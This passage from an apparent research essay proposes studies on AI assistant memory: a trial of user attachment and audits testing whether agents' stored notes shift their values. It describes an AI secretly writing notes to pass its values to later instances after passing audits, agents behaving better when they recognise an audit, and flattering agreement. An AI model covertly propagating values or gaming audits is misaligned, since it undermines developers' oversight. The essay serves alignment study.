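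The trial should use one pinned open model and give both groups the same instructions, but keep the assistant's memory empty for one group. Participants should choose their own topics and how often to talk, and nobody should pay them per session or send reminders, because memory may work mainly by bringing people back. To measure how much participants want the assistant, the researchers would pause it for three days in the first, third and sixth months and record how much of a small payment each person gives up to have it restored early.

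Kirk and colleagues' behavioural measure, whether people said goodbye to the AI, is less clear. People who said goodbye reported more sadness than those who didn't (65.6 versus 35.9 out of 100). But many people also said goodbye to the coldest version of the AI, and some of them felt worse afterwards.

The trial also needs to measure outcomes outside the chat. The researchers could ask participants at random times whom they consulted about their last personal decision and, with the participants' consent, count their calls and messages to friends. Li and colleagues recommend following people after use ends, to distinguish temporary relief from lasting change. They cite studies in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness, so the researchers should look for benefits too.

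A gap of 4 points or more, together with less advice-seeking from other people, would support the forecast. A 95% interval with its upper end below 4 points would count against it. A person might pay more to get back an assistant with memory because it holds her notes and she doesn't want to start again. The fall in liking makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A negative result wouldn't show what happens after several years, or whether memory seriously harms a few vulnerable people.

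### Values that shift after the audit

This forecast concerns agents that keep their own notes. In the LessWrong post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) argues that an agent that cannot learn on the job is like a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but is hard to employ. Herd concludes that developers will give agents memory, and that the agents will store beliefs as well as useful details such as where to file a report.

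Beliefs affect what a goal means in practice. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without gaining a new value. Similarly, training might teach an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If the agent later concludes that some animals or AIs count as people, and saves that conclusion, it will apply the same values very differently.

Herd thinks this will be hard to prevent, because the learning that shifts alignment is hard to separate from the learning that makes an agent useful. An agent that reflects on its stored conclusions might also settle into a stable set of values that is difficult to predict and could be better or worse than the original. Herd acknowledges that the post's evidence is thin. It includes reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. In April 2025, Herd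 knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, but programming agents such as Claude Code now write their own notes.

The May 2025 post from Redwood Research describes a more specific danger. An AI that almost always behaves well might occasionally object to how its developer treats AIs, and secretly write a note to make later instances care about this too. Values that aim at long-term influence spread more easily this way, because an AI that holds them has a reason to pass them on. A rare disposition could therefore become common after the model has passed its audits. The author called the risk speculative and expected research on it to become more productive once models used long-term memory better.

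A commenter called plex wrote under Herd's post that this is one of the main reasons most current alignment work will fail with future systems. Herd partly disagreed, arguing that aligning the underlying model would still help. The pseudonymous writer gwern was sceptical, saying that ChatGPT's saved facts had never made much difference and, later, that its newer memory hadn't made a big impact either.

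Both of gwern's remarks were about usefulness, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment. But gwern also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to draw on only a few other sessions at a time, which would make stored beliefs less able to build on each other. Another commenter, Raphael Roche, had the opposite experience: the model appeared to share Roche's values as its memory filled up, though a flattering assistant would give the same impression.

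Experiments have since shown that notes can change what agents do. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested eight models on scenarios refined to expose the problem. Stored traits such as impatience or thrift led agents to choose worse tool settings even where those traits were irrelevant, at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated rewriting can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, showed that stored notes can carry one agent's harmful goal to a later agent that did not start with it.

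None of these experiments shows that an agent in ordinary use has gradually changed its values. A testable forecast would be that, by the end of 2027, at least 10 of 100 agents that pass the same audit at launch will fail it with their own memory but pass it with that memory wiped. Each agent would need to do at least six months of ordinary work on the same model version.

Herd argued that researchers could already test for such changes in simple text environments, and the Redwood post suggests repeating audits during deployment. A study to settle the forecasts would repeat the audits and vary the agent's memory. At each audit, the auditors would copy the agent and test the copies in three conditions: with the agent's own memory, with that memory wiped, and with the memory of another agent that uses the same model and does a similar job. Testing copies keeps the original from storing notes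 about the audit. The auditors should also repeat any failed test, since an agent close to the pass mark will sometimes fail by chance.

| Own memory | Memory wiped | Another agent's memory | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Something that this agent stored |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | Notes of this kind, or long memories in general |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | A change outside the memory |
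| Passes | Passes | Passes | No shift that the audit can detect |

Simulations give the auditors a rough idea of when to test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work by Lam and colleagues in which agents' behaviour diverged markedly after about 1,000 interactions, but calls that figure an order-of-magnitude estimate. The auditors could test each agent at launch and after 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 interactions. An agent that handles ten tasks a day would reach about 1,800 interactions in six months.

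The audit has to distinguish changed values from better information. An agent that stops using a folder because its user has retired it is right to change its behavior. The auditors should therefore test for conduct that no stored fact could justify, such as hiding mistakes, deceiving a user or resisting correction. A shift in values should also appear in several unrelated situations. If behavior changes in only one situation, and deleting a single note reverses the change, a bad note is the simpler explanation, although Herd's argument would cover a single belief with wide consequences.

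If ten or more of the 100 agents failed, the result would support the forecast. If none failed, the result would rule out failure rates above about 3% and count against the forecast as worded. Even one failure would be the first clear example supporting the Redwood argument.

Some uncertainty would remain whatever the result. An agent might recognise an audit and behave better than usual. A change of tone might also be mistaken for a change of values. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations drifted away from their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions, and that a single corrective exchange restored it. The researchers say they measured the style of behaviour, not an underlying persona. Both Herd and the Redwood post also include learning that changes a model's weights, which a study of written notes can't test.

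This table sets out the four deciding studies.

| Testable wording | Deciding study | Counts for | Counts against | Stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, memory raises inappropriate agreement by at least 2 points in ordinary use of two leading assistants | Memory holdout on a pinned model, with graders who see neither group nor notes | A rise of 2 points or more, clearly above zero | A 95% interval that ends below 2 points | Whether the next model behaves the same way |
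| By the end of 2027, $q$ on everyday questions is at least 1.5 times as high after 400 sessions as after 200 in a leading assistant | Rebuilt snapshots from about 260 users, with human checks of every flagged answer | A ratio of 1.5 or more, without a matching rise in answers made safer | A plausible range for the ratio that ends below 1.5 | Larger memories and other designs |
| After six months, at least 4 points more people want the assistant more and like it less with memory than without | Randomised trial with free use, pauses in access and records of advice from other people | A gap of 4 points or more, and less advice from other people | A 95% interval that ends below 4 points | Effects over years, rare harms, and the cost of starting again without notes |
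| By the end of 2027, at least 10 of 100 agents that passed at launch fail with their own memory and pass with it wiped | Repeated audits with own, wiped and exchanged memories | Ten or more such agents, with failures in unrelated situations | No such agents | Agents that recognise the audit, and learning in the weights |
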